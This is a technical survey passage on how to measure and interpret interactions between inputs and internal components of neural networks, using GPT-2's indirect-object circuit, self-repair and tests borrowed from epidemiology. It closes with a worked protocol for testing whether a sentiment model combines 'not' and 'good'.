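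Both networks produce the same four outputs, so the interaction contrast is −1 for both and every index scores them identically. The AND–OR method can describe either network with a single OR interaction of size 1, although neither has a hidden unit that computes OR.

Inputs between 0 and 1 would separate these two networks, since A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.5 when a and b are both 0.5. But testing more inputs can't separate every pair of networks that work differently. The network b + ReLU(a − b) gives the same output as B for every pair of numbers, because both compute the larger of the two. Its hidden unit responds to a without b, whereas B's responds to b without a.

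Intervening on the hidden units does distinguish networks A and B. Setting A's second unit to zero changes the output to a + b, so the two inputs no longer interact. Setting B's only unit to zero leaves just a, so b has no effect on the output.

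## What interactions between internal components have shown

In the last example, setting one hidden unit to zero distinguished two small networks that input masking could not. Altering components in a language model likewise gives a score for parts inside the network, and it leaves the prompt intact, so the model still reads ordinary text. A score for two attention heads at least indicates where some of the computation happens, whereas a score for the tokens "not" and "good" doesn't show how the model combines them.

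An interaction score from patching still does not identify a mechanism. Patching mixes activations from two prompts, a state that a single prompt may never produce, and the score measures the size of a joint effect but not the route by which it reaches the output. Unlike tokens, components can also feed one another, which by itself creates an interaction. Suppose an early head writes the number 1, a later head copies it, and only the later head affects the output. The output is 1 with both heads intact and 0 if a researcher ablates either or both, so the interaction contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, even though the heads only pass on a number and never combine two pieces of information.

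### The interaction inside a patching effect

As the opening section showed, the two directions of activation patching differ by an interaction contrast. Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn this into a general account of what patching measures. They use a clean prompt, which calls for the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. Let Y(m, r) be the output when the component's activation comes from prompt m and everything that travels past it in the residual stream comes from prompt r, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

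pure effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

net effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

and so net effect = pure effect + interaction. The pure effect comes from restoring the component in a corrupted run, and the net effect from corrupting it in a clean run, which is the more common experiment. A researcher who runs only that experiment gets the sum and can't tell how much of it is interaction.

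The size of the interaction depends on how far the prompts push the model apart. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. Both are vectors. Now move the component a fraction s of the way from corrupted to clean, and the rest a fraction t, and call the output g(s, t). The interaction measures how much the effect of moving s changes as t goes from 0 to 1, so it equals the average of ∂²g/∂s∂t over all s and t between 0 and 1. By the chain rule,

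interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

|interaction| ≤ |δ_M| × |δ_B| × (largest curvature)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the same range. This extends the earlier rule for a single output curve, with the whole downstream network in place of the curve. If the average curvature stays about the same, moving only the component halfway should halve the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried this on six heads in GPT-2 small and found roughly that straight-line pattern.

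The formula doesn't show where the curvature is. It could be in a later MLP that combines two signals, in the attention weights of a later head, or in a normalization step that affects every component alike.

### A circuit with known roles

The main test case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that a team led by Kevin Wang described in 2023. It handles *indirect object identification*, such as completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The team assigned 26 of the model's 144 attention heads to the circuit.

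Three duplicate-token heads and four induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The induction heads need information from two previous-token heads to do this. Four S-inhibition heads pass the signal on to three name movers, steering their attention away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and eight backup name movers matter mainly when the name movers are missing.

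Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompts used three new names, so no name was repeated. The output is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
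| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads. Restoring it alone multiplies the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 13, but corrupting it in an otherwise clean run divides them by only 1.3. L9H6, a name mover, has the second-largest pure effect but a negative net effect, so anyone who tested heads only by corrupting them would conclude that it harms the task.

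The signs of the scores match the heads' roles quite well, except in three of the eight backup heads. The name movers and the other five backup heads have negative interactions. The heads that detect the repeated name have pure effects near zero and positive interactions, because their signal is useful only when other heads act on it. The negative name movers have negative pure effects and positive interactions. Wang's team had assigned these roles years earlier, so the agreement is evidence that the scores carry information about function.

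Ranking heads by net effect or pure effect alone would not recover the circuit. All nine heads that detect the repetition rank in the top 26 by net effect, but only one does by pure effect. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect and between 15th and 128th by net effect. For 22 of the 26 heads in the table, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts exceeds the size of its mean, so the averages describe the population of prompts better than any single prompt.

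### Which heads interact with each other

A head's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole doesn't show which other heads it interacts with. To find those, Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted two heads at a time and left everything else clean. Their pair scores have the opposite sign from the interaction contrast, so a dependence between two helpful heads appears as a negative number in their tables.

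The contrast is positive for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects repetition, ranging from 0.004 to 0.503. Each head in a pair matters less once the other is removed, as in the chain of two copying heads. This fits the published circuit.

The eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover all have negative contrasts, although the heads in each pair do not back each other up. Corrupting the S-inhibition head L8H6 roughly halves the harm that the two negative name movers do, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41, so they depend on it. The contrast is negative only because the dependent head is harmful. A negative contrast can therefore mean either redundancy or dependence, and telling them apart requires the separate effects.

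The backup heads show most clearly that the sign of a head's interaction doesn't establish its role. Four of them resemble name movers and have negative interactions with the rest of the model, as one would expect if they could stand in for the name movers. But for three of the four, corrupting all three name movers changes the head's net effect by at most 0.02, so their interaction must come mostly from something else. L10H2 does act as a backup, although its interaction with the rest of the model is only −0.07. When the name movers are corrupted, its net effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 switches from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

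*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searches for backup heads by ablating the name movers and ranking the remaining heads by how much each one's effect on the output grows. With three heads removed, the change in another head's effect is exactly the sum of seven interactions: one with each removed head, one with each pair of them and one with all three. The method gets this sum without estimating the seven terms separately.

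The ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Some of this success is to be expected, because Wang's team had picked the eight backups by their effects after knocking out the name movers. A second experiment avoids that problem. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. When Gong and colleagues also held the eight backups at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond, the difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups as a group therefore account for some of the repair. This is compatible with three of them hardly changing in the other study, especially since Gong and colleagues rank heads by changes across the whole output distribution, not just in the two names.

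Pair scores can also correct an existing account of a circuit. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and earlier researchers had described its first few MLPs mostly as a chain. In a pure chain, ablating two MLPs together should do less damage than the sum of ablating each alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the MLP in layer 1 worsened performance by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 worsened it by 0.517, but ablating both worsened it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, because the two partly do the same job.

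A contrast alone doesn't show the route between two heads. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces contributions backwards through a single run of the model. An attention head matches a *query* at the current position with a *key* at each available position, then uses the resulting weights to mix the *values* at those positions. For the name movers, S-inhibition heads were among the sources of the queries in every case but among the sources of the keys in only 48%, in line with the published circuit. However, components in layer 0 received high scores whether or not the prompt contained the task, so a large contribution doesn't establish that a component matters for the behaviour.

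#### Removing everything costs less than removing the circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared the 26 circuit heads with the other 118. Corrupting the circuit alone lowered the logit difference by 4.75, more than the 3.68 from corrupting all 144 heads. Corrupting the circuit alone also had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the gap. When the circuit is intact, corrupting these heads lowers performance by 1.44. When the circuit is corrupted, they push towards the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raises performance by 1.08. The contrast between the two groups is therefore 1.44 + 1.08 = 2.52. A common test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The loss of 1.44 on that test is accurate for a model with an intact circuit, but it is not a fixed amount that the other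 heads contribute.

### The same circuit with another corrupted prompt

The interaction scores depend heavily on the corrupted prompt, which is the reference point. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues made it by swapping the two names, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by pure and net effect had a correlation of 0.92. With three new names, the correlation fell to 0.51 for the same model and task. The new prompts moved the activations further, which allows larger interactions under the bound.

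A prompt with three new names creates interactions that a more similar prompt, with swapped names, would avoid, but it also makes the induction heads visible. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so much of the network's mechanism for detecting repetition does the same thing on it as on the original prompt, and patching that mechanism has little effect. When heads are ranked by net effect with swapped names, none of the four induction heads is in the top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second with three new names.

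Artificial models can also mislead. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting models to test methods for finding circuits because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component on any pair of prompts in 99 of 129 such programs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so patching a variable affects only the steps that read it. An interaction can arise only if one of those steps also reads something else that differs between the prompts, for example when it compares two counts.

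These programs have mechanisms, often with several steps, so a component that shows no interaction with the rest of the model may still work together with other components. A method could also pass a benchmark built from such programs without being tested on the interactions found in GPT-2.

### Self-repair and the final normalization layer

Researchers use the term *self-repair* when other components compensate for an ablated one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. Some of the effect has a more mundane explanation than the name suggests.

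Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the amount the logit falls when they ablate the head. If the head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Some of this comes from the last normalization layer, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

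change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so self-repair is 0.19 even though no other head or MLP has responded. The effect is smaller for a logit difference because the rescaling multiplies only the difference, not the full logit. For the difference of 2.57 in the name task, the same 2% adds only about 0.05 before accounting for the head's removal.

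The share of self-repair that comes from normalization is hard to estimate. Rushing and Nanda give a figure of around 30%, but they describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct contribution and elsewhere as a share of the self-repair. These shares can differ a lot. For example, if self-repair restores 60% of a head's contribution and normalization alone restores 30% of that contribution, normalization accounts for half of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda had to cap extreme values to get an average, and they treat the figure as a sign that the effect matters, not as a precise estimate.

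Researchers have also found *anti-erasure*, in which a neuron normally cancels part of what an attention head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. The interaction contrast between the head and the neuron is 0.3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.7. Anti-erasure resembles backup, but differs in that the neuron doesn't take over the head's function.

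#### Later work on the same question

Normalization doesn't explain the backup heads in the name task. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalization factors at their original values, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the method separated them from other heads even better. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but didn't reveal the backups, so compensation isn't just a response to a large disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model, where compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, not on the size of the change.

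Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly anti-erasure on a larger scale. They moved a component's activation in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, rather than deleting the component. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. In four models judging whether statements were true, the contributions of downstream units usually changed gradually. For 68 of 81 such units, the contribution rose or fell with the size of the change, and 52 of those 68 had been opposing the altered component all along.

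In the name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the name movers. L10H7 was by far the strongest. Earlier researchers had found that it suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. The gradual change is good evidence against a sudden switch. The evidence for a straight-line relationship is weaker, because a quadratic curve predicted the held-out steps better in the true-or-false task.

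Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the change in the units they audited to normalization. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because deleting an activation usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, whereas swapping it for another needn't. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization matters for deletion.

Results that look like self-repair can arise in a system that only adds its components' contributions. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, points out that patching measures the difference between a component's values on two inputs, while ablation measures its value on one input. Suppose two components each contribute +2 on the first input and −0.5 on the second, giving sums of +4 and −1, and the sign of the sum decides the answer. Patching either component from the first input into the second changes the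 sum from −1 to +1.5 and flips the answer. Deleting either one leaves +2 on the first input and −0.5 on the second, so neither answer changes. Each component therefore looks decisive under patching and dispensable under ablation, even though no repair occurs and the interaction contrast is zero.

### Two rows that matter only together

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, report a much more extreme interaction in DNABERT-2, a model that predicts hidden pieces of DNA sequences. They zeroed individual rows of the matrix that an MLP uses to write to the residual stream. Zeroing one row in layer 9 raised the model's loss by 0.022, and zeroing another in the same layer raised it by 0.006. Zeroing both raised it by 2.04. They call the excess of 2.01 over the sum of the separate increases "pairwise epistasis", a term from genetics.

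A second measurement supports this result. Ten rows were removed in many combinations, and models were fitted to some of the results. On the held-out combinations, a model with pair terms explained 79% of the variance, while an additive model explained 58%. The same two rows had the largest of the 45 pair terms.

The experiment identifies two specific rows of weights whose joint removal does serious damage, which testing rows one at a time would not have found. It doesn't show what the rows compute or whether one compensates when the other is removed. Both rows write in the same layer, so neither can feed the other and the interaction must arise downstream, as with the same-layer heads in the ProxySPEX study. It might also arise because loss rises steeply as damage accumulates, much as a logistic curve made additive cues look like an AND gate. If a single curve explains the interactions,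 the largest ones should be between the rows with the largest separate effects, so comparing interactions with separate effects across all 45 pairs would be a useful check.

A pair of rows in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, does the opposite. Removing the first raised the loss by 287% and removing the second raised it by 2.2%, but removing both raised it by only 2.1%. Because the result was so odd, Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the experiment with separately written code, and they got the same values. They offer no mechanism, and they present both cases as proof that such interactions exist in individual models, not as claims about models in general.

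### Features instead of heads

The architecture divides a network into heads, MLPs and rows, but the computation may not divide into the same units. A *crosscoder* is a second network that learns a different set of units, called *features*. It reconstructs the activations at several layers from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives an interaction measure from an attempt to prove bounds on a model's loss. Each neuron in an MLP receives a sum of contributions from the active features. The proof is shorter if it uses only the largest contribution at each neuron, but ignoring the others introduces an error. The measure is each ignored feature's share of a bound on that error:

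interaction with the largest feature = |smaller feature's contribution| × size of the neuron's output weights

apart from a normalizing constant. This is cheap to compute, but it is not an interaction contrast. Take a neuron that applies ReLU, with contributions of 3 and 2. It outputs 5 with both, 3 or 2 with one and 0 with neither, so the contrast is 0. If the contributions are 3 and −2, the outputs are 1, 3, 0 and 0, and the contrast is −2. The measure gives both cases the same score, because it records how much the features overlap at a neuron and not whether their effects fail to add.

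In a small model that writes stories, adding a penalty on this overlap while training the crosscoder raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder rebuilt the activations. In the second layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

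The language model was the same in both cases; only the list of features had changed. Interactions between features therefore depend partly on how a researcher divides up the activations, just as recoding a protein's states moved part of an interaction into main effects. A list with fewer interactions may be closer to the steps the model takes, or merely easier to work with. The crosscoders' features recovered over 90% of the performance attributable to the MLP in the first layer but only 13% in the last, so a low interaction score in the last layer could reflect what the features leave out.

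## Tests that connect an interaction score to a mechanism

An interaction score does not identify a mechanism by itself, but researchers can test competing explanations for it. The simplest tests require only the ranking of four outputs, while the most demanding require altering a single path inside the network.

### Sign reversal

Suppose adding "good" after "truly" makes a sentiment model more likely to answer "positive", but adding it after "not" makes that answer less likely. The effect of "good" then changes sign depending on the preceding word, which cannot happen if the probability of "positive" is an increasing function of an additive score.

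The proof is short. Let the output be h(s), where s is a sum of separate effects and h is an increasing curve. Hold every factor except i fixed, and let r be the score without factor i. Adding factor i changes the output by

h(r + bᵢ) − h(r)

With an increasing curve, going from r to r + bᵢ raises the output if bᵢ is positive and lowers it if bᵢ is negative, whatever r is. The other factors affect r but not bᵢ, so they can change the size of the effect but never its sign. A single reversal in sign therefore rules out every increasing curve, whereas Costantino and colleagues had to try power transformations one by one.

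Loftus (1978) made this point in *On interpretation of interactions* to memory researchers, who measure how often people recall something but want to know how much those people have stored. For example, recall might fall from 90% to 80% over a delay in one condition, and from 60% to 40% in another.

| Scale | Loss in first condition | Loss in second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of recall, p | 0.10 | 0.20 |
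| Log-odds of recall | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Stored strength q, if p = 1 − e^(−q) | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Depending on the scale, people forget faster in the first condition, faster in the second, or equally fast in both. Only a crossover interaction, in which the ranking of one factor's levels depends on the other factor, remains under every increasing transformation of the scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of the distinction between interactions that a change of scale can remove and those it can't.

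A researcher has to check both factors, because one may reverse when the other does not. A factor's effects at the two levels of the other factor are its average effect plus and minus half the interaction contrast, so it reverses when half the contrast is larger than its average effect. In the opening table of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the average effects are 0.35 and 0.45 and half the contrast is 0.15, so neither factor reverses. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, state that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two table is always uninterpretable.

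#### Rankings of more than four outputs

Biologists can often rank genotypes by fitness without measuring fitness precisely, for example by letting two strains compete. In *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data*, Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues (2017) worked out what such rankings imply about interactions. Two factors give four outputs, which can be ranked in 24 ways. Sixteen of these rankings contain a reversal and so imply an interaction on every increasing scale.

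With three factors, each of the eight outputs is "even" or "odd" according to the number of factors present. The ranking of the outputs fixes the sign of the three-way contrast if one label never falls behind the other in a running count from the highest output to the lowest. Each output with the leading label can then be paired with a lower output that enters the contrast with the opposite sign. Of the 40,320 possible rankings, 16,128 (40%) pass this test. A ranking that passes rules out both a plain sum of single effects and pairwise interactions and any increasing function of that sum. The share that passes falls to 22% for four factors and 12% for five.

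The conclusion can depend on a single doubtful comparison. In data on three HIV mutations, the fitness ranking implied a positive three-way interaction, but only if the virus with none of the mutations was fitter than the virus with one particular mutation. The p-value for that comparison was 0.47, so Crona and colleagues recommended more measurements of that pair, one of 28 possible pairs.

Factors with three levels allow a further test, which can reject every increasing curve even when no effect changes sign. Loftus gives this example:

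| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Row 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Row 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column falls from top to bottom. Suppose the outputs were an increasing function of a row score r plus a column score c. Since 0.70 is greater than 0.65, r₁ + c₂ > r₂ + c₃. Since 0.45 is greater than 0.35, r₂ + c₁ > r₃ + c₂. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives r₁ + c₁ > r₃ + c₃, but the table has 0.50 in row 1, column 1 and 0.55 in row 3, column 3, so the outputs can't have this form. Someone studying a language model could run this test with three strengths of wording for each cue.

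All of these tests miss many real combinations. A unit that responds only to "Nobel" and "Peace" together gives outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1, which contain no reversal, so finding no reversal is not evidence against a combination. Noise can also create a false reversal, so each of the two effects must be clearly different from zero, as well as significantly different from the other.

#### A reversal caused by softmax

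The proof assumes that the output depends on one score. A token's probability depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary, so one cue can reverse the direction of another cue's effect on that probability, even when each logit is additive. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits of 0, −10 and 0. Cue 1 adds 2 to A's logit and 3 to B's, and cue 2 adds 15 to B's. Cue 1 raises A's probability from about 50% to 88% when cue 2 is absent, but lowers it from about 0.7% to 0.2% when cue 2 is present.

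| Probability of A | Cue 1 absent | Cue 1 present |
|---|---|---|
| Cue 2 absent | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Cue 2 present | 0.0066 | 0.0025 |

Without cue 2, B's probability is negligible and C is the main alternative to A, so cue 1 raises A's probability. With cue 2, B is the main alternative, and cue 1 raises B's logit more than A's, so A's probability falls. Switching to the log-probability of A, or to its log-odds against all other tokens, doesn't remove this reversal, because both rise and fall with A's probability.

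The difference between two logits doesn't have this problem, because cue 1 always raises A by 2 relative to C and lowers it by 1 relative to B. When a model has only two answers, the probability is an increasing function of one logit difference, so the proof applies. With a full vocabulary, the researcher should pick two tokens in advance and test the difference between their logits.

The final normalization step can reverse a cue's effect even on a logit difference. Suppose a cue adds 1 to the difference before normalization and also makes the residual stream 20% longer. If the stream's original length is 1, a difference of 1 rises to 2/1.2 = 1.67, while a difference of 10 falls to 11/1.2 = 9.17. Repeating the runs with the normalization factor frozen would show whether normalization caused the reversal. If the reversal remains, some other part of the network does more than add the two cues,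 but this test doesn't identify which part.

### Cases that need both factors

A yes-or-no outcome allows a more specific conclusion. Epidemiologists describe a disease as having several *sufficient causes*, each a set of conditions that together bring it about. VanderWeele and Robins (2006), in *A Theory of Sufficient Cause Interactions*, derived tests for whether two factors must belong to the same set. Their later paper, *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions* (2008), gives conditions that hold even if a factor sometimes prevents the outcome.

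Let p₁₁ be the share of individuals who have the outcome when both factors are present, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the shares with only the first or only the second, and p₀₀ the share with neither. The stricter condition is

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ > 0

If p₁₁ exceeds p₁₀ + p₀₁, some individuals must have the outcome with both factors but not with either one alone. Otherwise, everyone who has the outcome with both factors would also have it with at least one of them alone, so p₁₁ could not exceed the sum.

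The easier condition uses the full interaction contrast:

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ > 0

The condition that adds p₀₀ is valid only if neither factor prevents the outcome in any individual. Individuals who have the outcome with neither factor would then also have it with either factor alone, so p₁₀ + p₀₁ counts them twice, and adding p₀₀ corrects for this. Both this condition and the one without p₀₀ require the four groups to be comparable in other respects.

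The lung cancer figures in the opening section meet the stricter condition, since 0.0450 − 0.0067 − 0.0095 = 0.0288. If the groups are comparable, at least 2.88% of people would develop lung cancer with both exposures but not with just one. This conclusion doesn't depend on choosing between differences and ratios, because it is about how many people need both exposures. Failing the test doesn't show that nobody needs both. For example, if each factor alone produces the outcome in half the population, the stricter condition can't hold, however many people need both.

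*General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) extends the conditions to any number of factors. With three factors, a positive three-way term in a regression is not enough to establish a sufficient cause interaction, even if no factor ever prevents the outcome. VanderWeele and Richardson applied the tests to smoking and two gene variants in 215 people with bladder cancer and 191 without. The estimates suggested a three-way interaction if at least two of the factors never prevent cancer, but pointed against one without that assumption. Every confidence interval included zero.

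#### Why this is still not contact between parts

VanderWeele and Richardson describe two gene variants that each stop the production of a different protein. Either protein is enough to block a trait, so the trait appears only in individuals with both variants. The output is 0 with neither variant or only one, and 1 with both. This is the clearest possible case of needing both factors, yet the variants act on separate proteins and no mechanism becomes active only when both are present.

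Plain addition can give the same result when the outcome depends on a threshold, much as it imitated an AND gate on the logistic curve. For example, a model might answer "yes" when a logit difference is above zero. If the difference starts at −3 and each of two cues adds 2, the model answers "yes" only when both cues are present, even though their effects on the difference simply add.

#### Reading the pattern from a model

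Epidemiologists have to infer these patterns from averages because they can't observe the same person under all four conditions. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, recount how earlier researchers mapped the 16 possible individual response patterns onto nine types of sufficient cause. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* points out that data on two factors supply only four quantities. These are too few to determine how common each type is.

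A researcher can run all four versions of each prompt through a language model and read the pattern from the greedy answers, which the model produces by choosing the most probable token at every step. Suppose 100 prompts give the following results, where 1 means that the model gives the answer of interest.

| Neither cue | First only | Second only | Both | Prompts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
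| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | Needs both cues |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | Either cue is enough |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | Only the first cue matters |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Only the second cue matters |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Always gives the answer |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Never gives the answer |

The four shares are 10%, 40%, 40% and 70%. The interaction contrast is zero and the stricter quantity is −10%, so both tests fail even though 20 prompts need both cues. The 20 prompts in which either cue alone is enough offset those 20.

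Reading the patterns directly also avoids the assumption that a cue never prevents the answer, since the table shows any prompt where it does. Recording the logit differences as well would show which of the 20 prompts merely cross a threshold, because their contrast in logits would be close to zero.

### Fitting the scale

When there is no reversal, a researcher can fit a single curve to many cues, as Sailer and Harms did with mutations, and compare the claimed pair with the curve's prediction. The formula for softmax is known, so the researcher only needs to estimate a curve for nonlinear steps inside the network.

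Suppose ten other cues all follow the curve y = s², where s is zero or more. The output is 0 with neither of two words, 1 with either word alone, and 7 with both. On this curve, each word adds 1 to s, so the predicted output for both is 2² = 4. The interaction contrast is 7 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 5. The curve accounts for 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2 of this, leaving 3 to explain.

The test assumes that the pair passes through the same curve as the other cues. A clear remainder rules out that shared curve, but the two words might pass through a different curve of their own. The remainder also doesn't show what kind of interaction is present. Hallgrímsdóttir and Yuster (2008) criticize standard tests for gene interaction for this limitation in *A complete classification of epistatic two-locus models*. They sorted the possible tables for two genes with three genotypes each by their pattern of departures from a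 sum, and found 387 types, or 69 after merging those that differ only in labelling.

The main danger, which Sailer and Harms raised, is that a flexible curve could account for an interaction that a real mechanism produces. For example, a curve fitted to the pair's own four outputs could rise gently to 1 and then steeply to 7, leaving no interaction to explain. The more flexible the curve is, the closer this test comes to a test of rankings alone.

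In a neural network, a real combination is often a curve applied to a sum. A unit that detects "Nobel Peace" might start at −1 and receive +1 from each word, so its input is −1 with neither word, 0 with one and 1 with both. ReLU turns these values into 0, 0 and 1. This curve is the mechanism, and it differs from a general levelling-off only in that few other words feed the unit. The researcher should therefore estimate the curve from cues outside the claimed pair and check that it predicts other pairs before using it. Randomized networks can give another baseline for the size of the remainder.

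### Networks with known answers

A method meant to reveal mechanisms should work on networks whose mechanisms researchers already know. For the bracket languages in an earlier section, researchers knew the rule but not the internal steps the networks used. Most Tracr programs have known steps but show no interaction.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built a more useful set of networks. They hard-coded six transformers to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They then made 100 variants of each, with different weights and architectures but the same steps. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

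The method for telling the networks apart uses their internal activations. It makes altered copies of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, then checks whether the network resembles its own copies more than it resembles another network. A score near 1 means this comparison can't separate the two networks, and 0 means it always can. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

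The same 600 networks could test an interaction method. If the networks also gave similar answers on masked lists, token scores would barely separate sorting from counting, but scores for internal components should. Separating them would be good evidence that the method responds to internal steps, though trained networks may be much less tidy than hard-coded ones. The activation comparison can show that two networks work alike, but it doesn't identify the parts that combine information.

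### Predictions about a path

The most demanding test requires a claim about a particular route through the network, specific enough for an intervention to refute. In *path patching*, a researcher replaces one component's output only where a chosen later component receives it, whereas ordinary activation patching changes what every later component receives.

The prediction should cover the interaction contrast as well as the final answer, because cutting a path can damage the answer by removing one word's separate effect, even if the interaction arises elsewhere. The researcher measures all four cells with the path intact and again with it cut, for eight runs in total. The difference between the two contrasts is a three-way interaction among the first word, the second word and the path.

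VanderWeele and Richardson give a logical version of this test. Suppose a third variable switches on exactly when two causes are both present, and it alone determines the outcome. The two causes interact as long as the third variable depends on them, but the interaction disappears if a researcher sets that variable directly, because neither cause can then affect the outcome. In a network, the third variable could be the output of a single unit.

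If the contrast disappears when the path is cut, the interaction depends on that path, but the words may combine somewhere else. For example, cutting a path that only copies "Nobel" to a later position would remove the interaction, as in the earlier chain of two heads. To find where the words combine, the researcher can compute the contrast on internal activations. For the "Nobel Peace" unit, the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 before ReLU and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 after it, so the words combine at the ReLU.

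A path test can miss a real mechanism if backup components take over when the path is cut. It can also falsely confirm a mechanism if the replacement disrupts the network so much that any interaction would disappear. Taking the replacement from a similar, ordinary prompt makes such disruption less likely, and cutting other paths of similar size provides a comparison.

### A protocol for one pair of tokens

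Suppose someone claims that a sentiment model combines "not" and "good" to reach the verdict "negative". The numbers below are invented.

1. **Fix the measurement first.** The output is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". "Truly" replaces "not", and "long" replaces "good", so every version is ordinary English. The researcher also chooses 200 reviews before seeing any scores.

2. **Measure and publish all four cells.** For one review, they are:

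   | | "long" | "good" |
   |---|---|---|
   | "truly" | 0.2 | 2.5 |
   | "not" | 0.1 | −2.0 |

   The contrast is −2.0 − 0.1 − 2.5 + 0.2 = −4.4.

3. **Look for a reversal.** "Good" adds 2.3 after "truly" and subtracts 2.1 after "not". The researcher repeats this with other replacement words and with the normalization factor frozen. If the reversal remains, no increasing curve of an additive score can explain it. If there were no reversal, the next step would be to estimate a curve from other words and examine the remainder.

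4. **Read the verdicts.** Only "not good" gives "negative", so this review needs both words. The researcher counts how many of the 200 reviews follow the same pattern.

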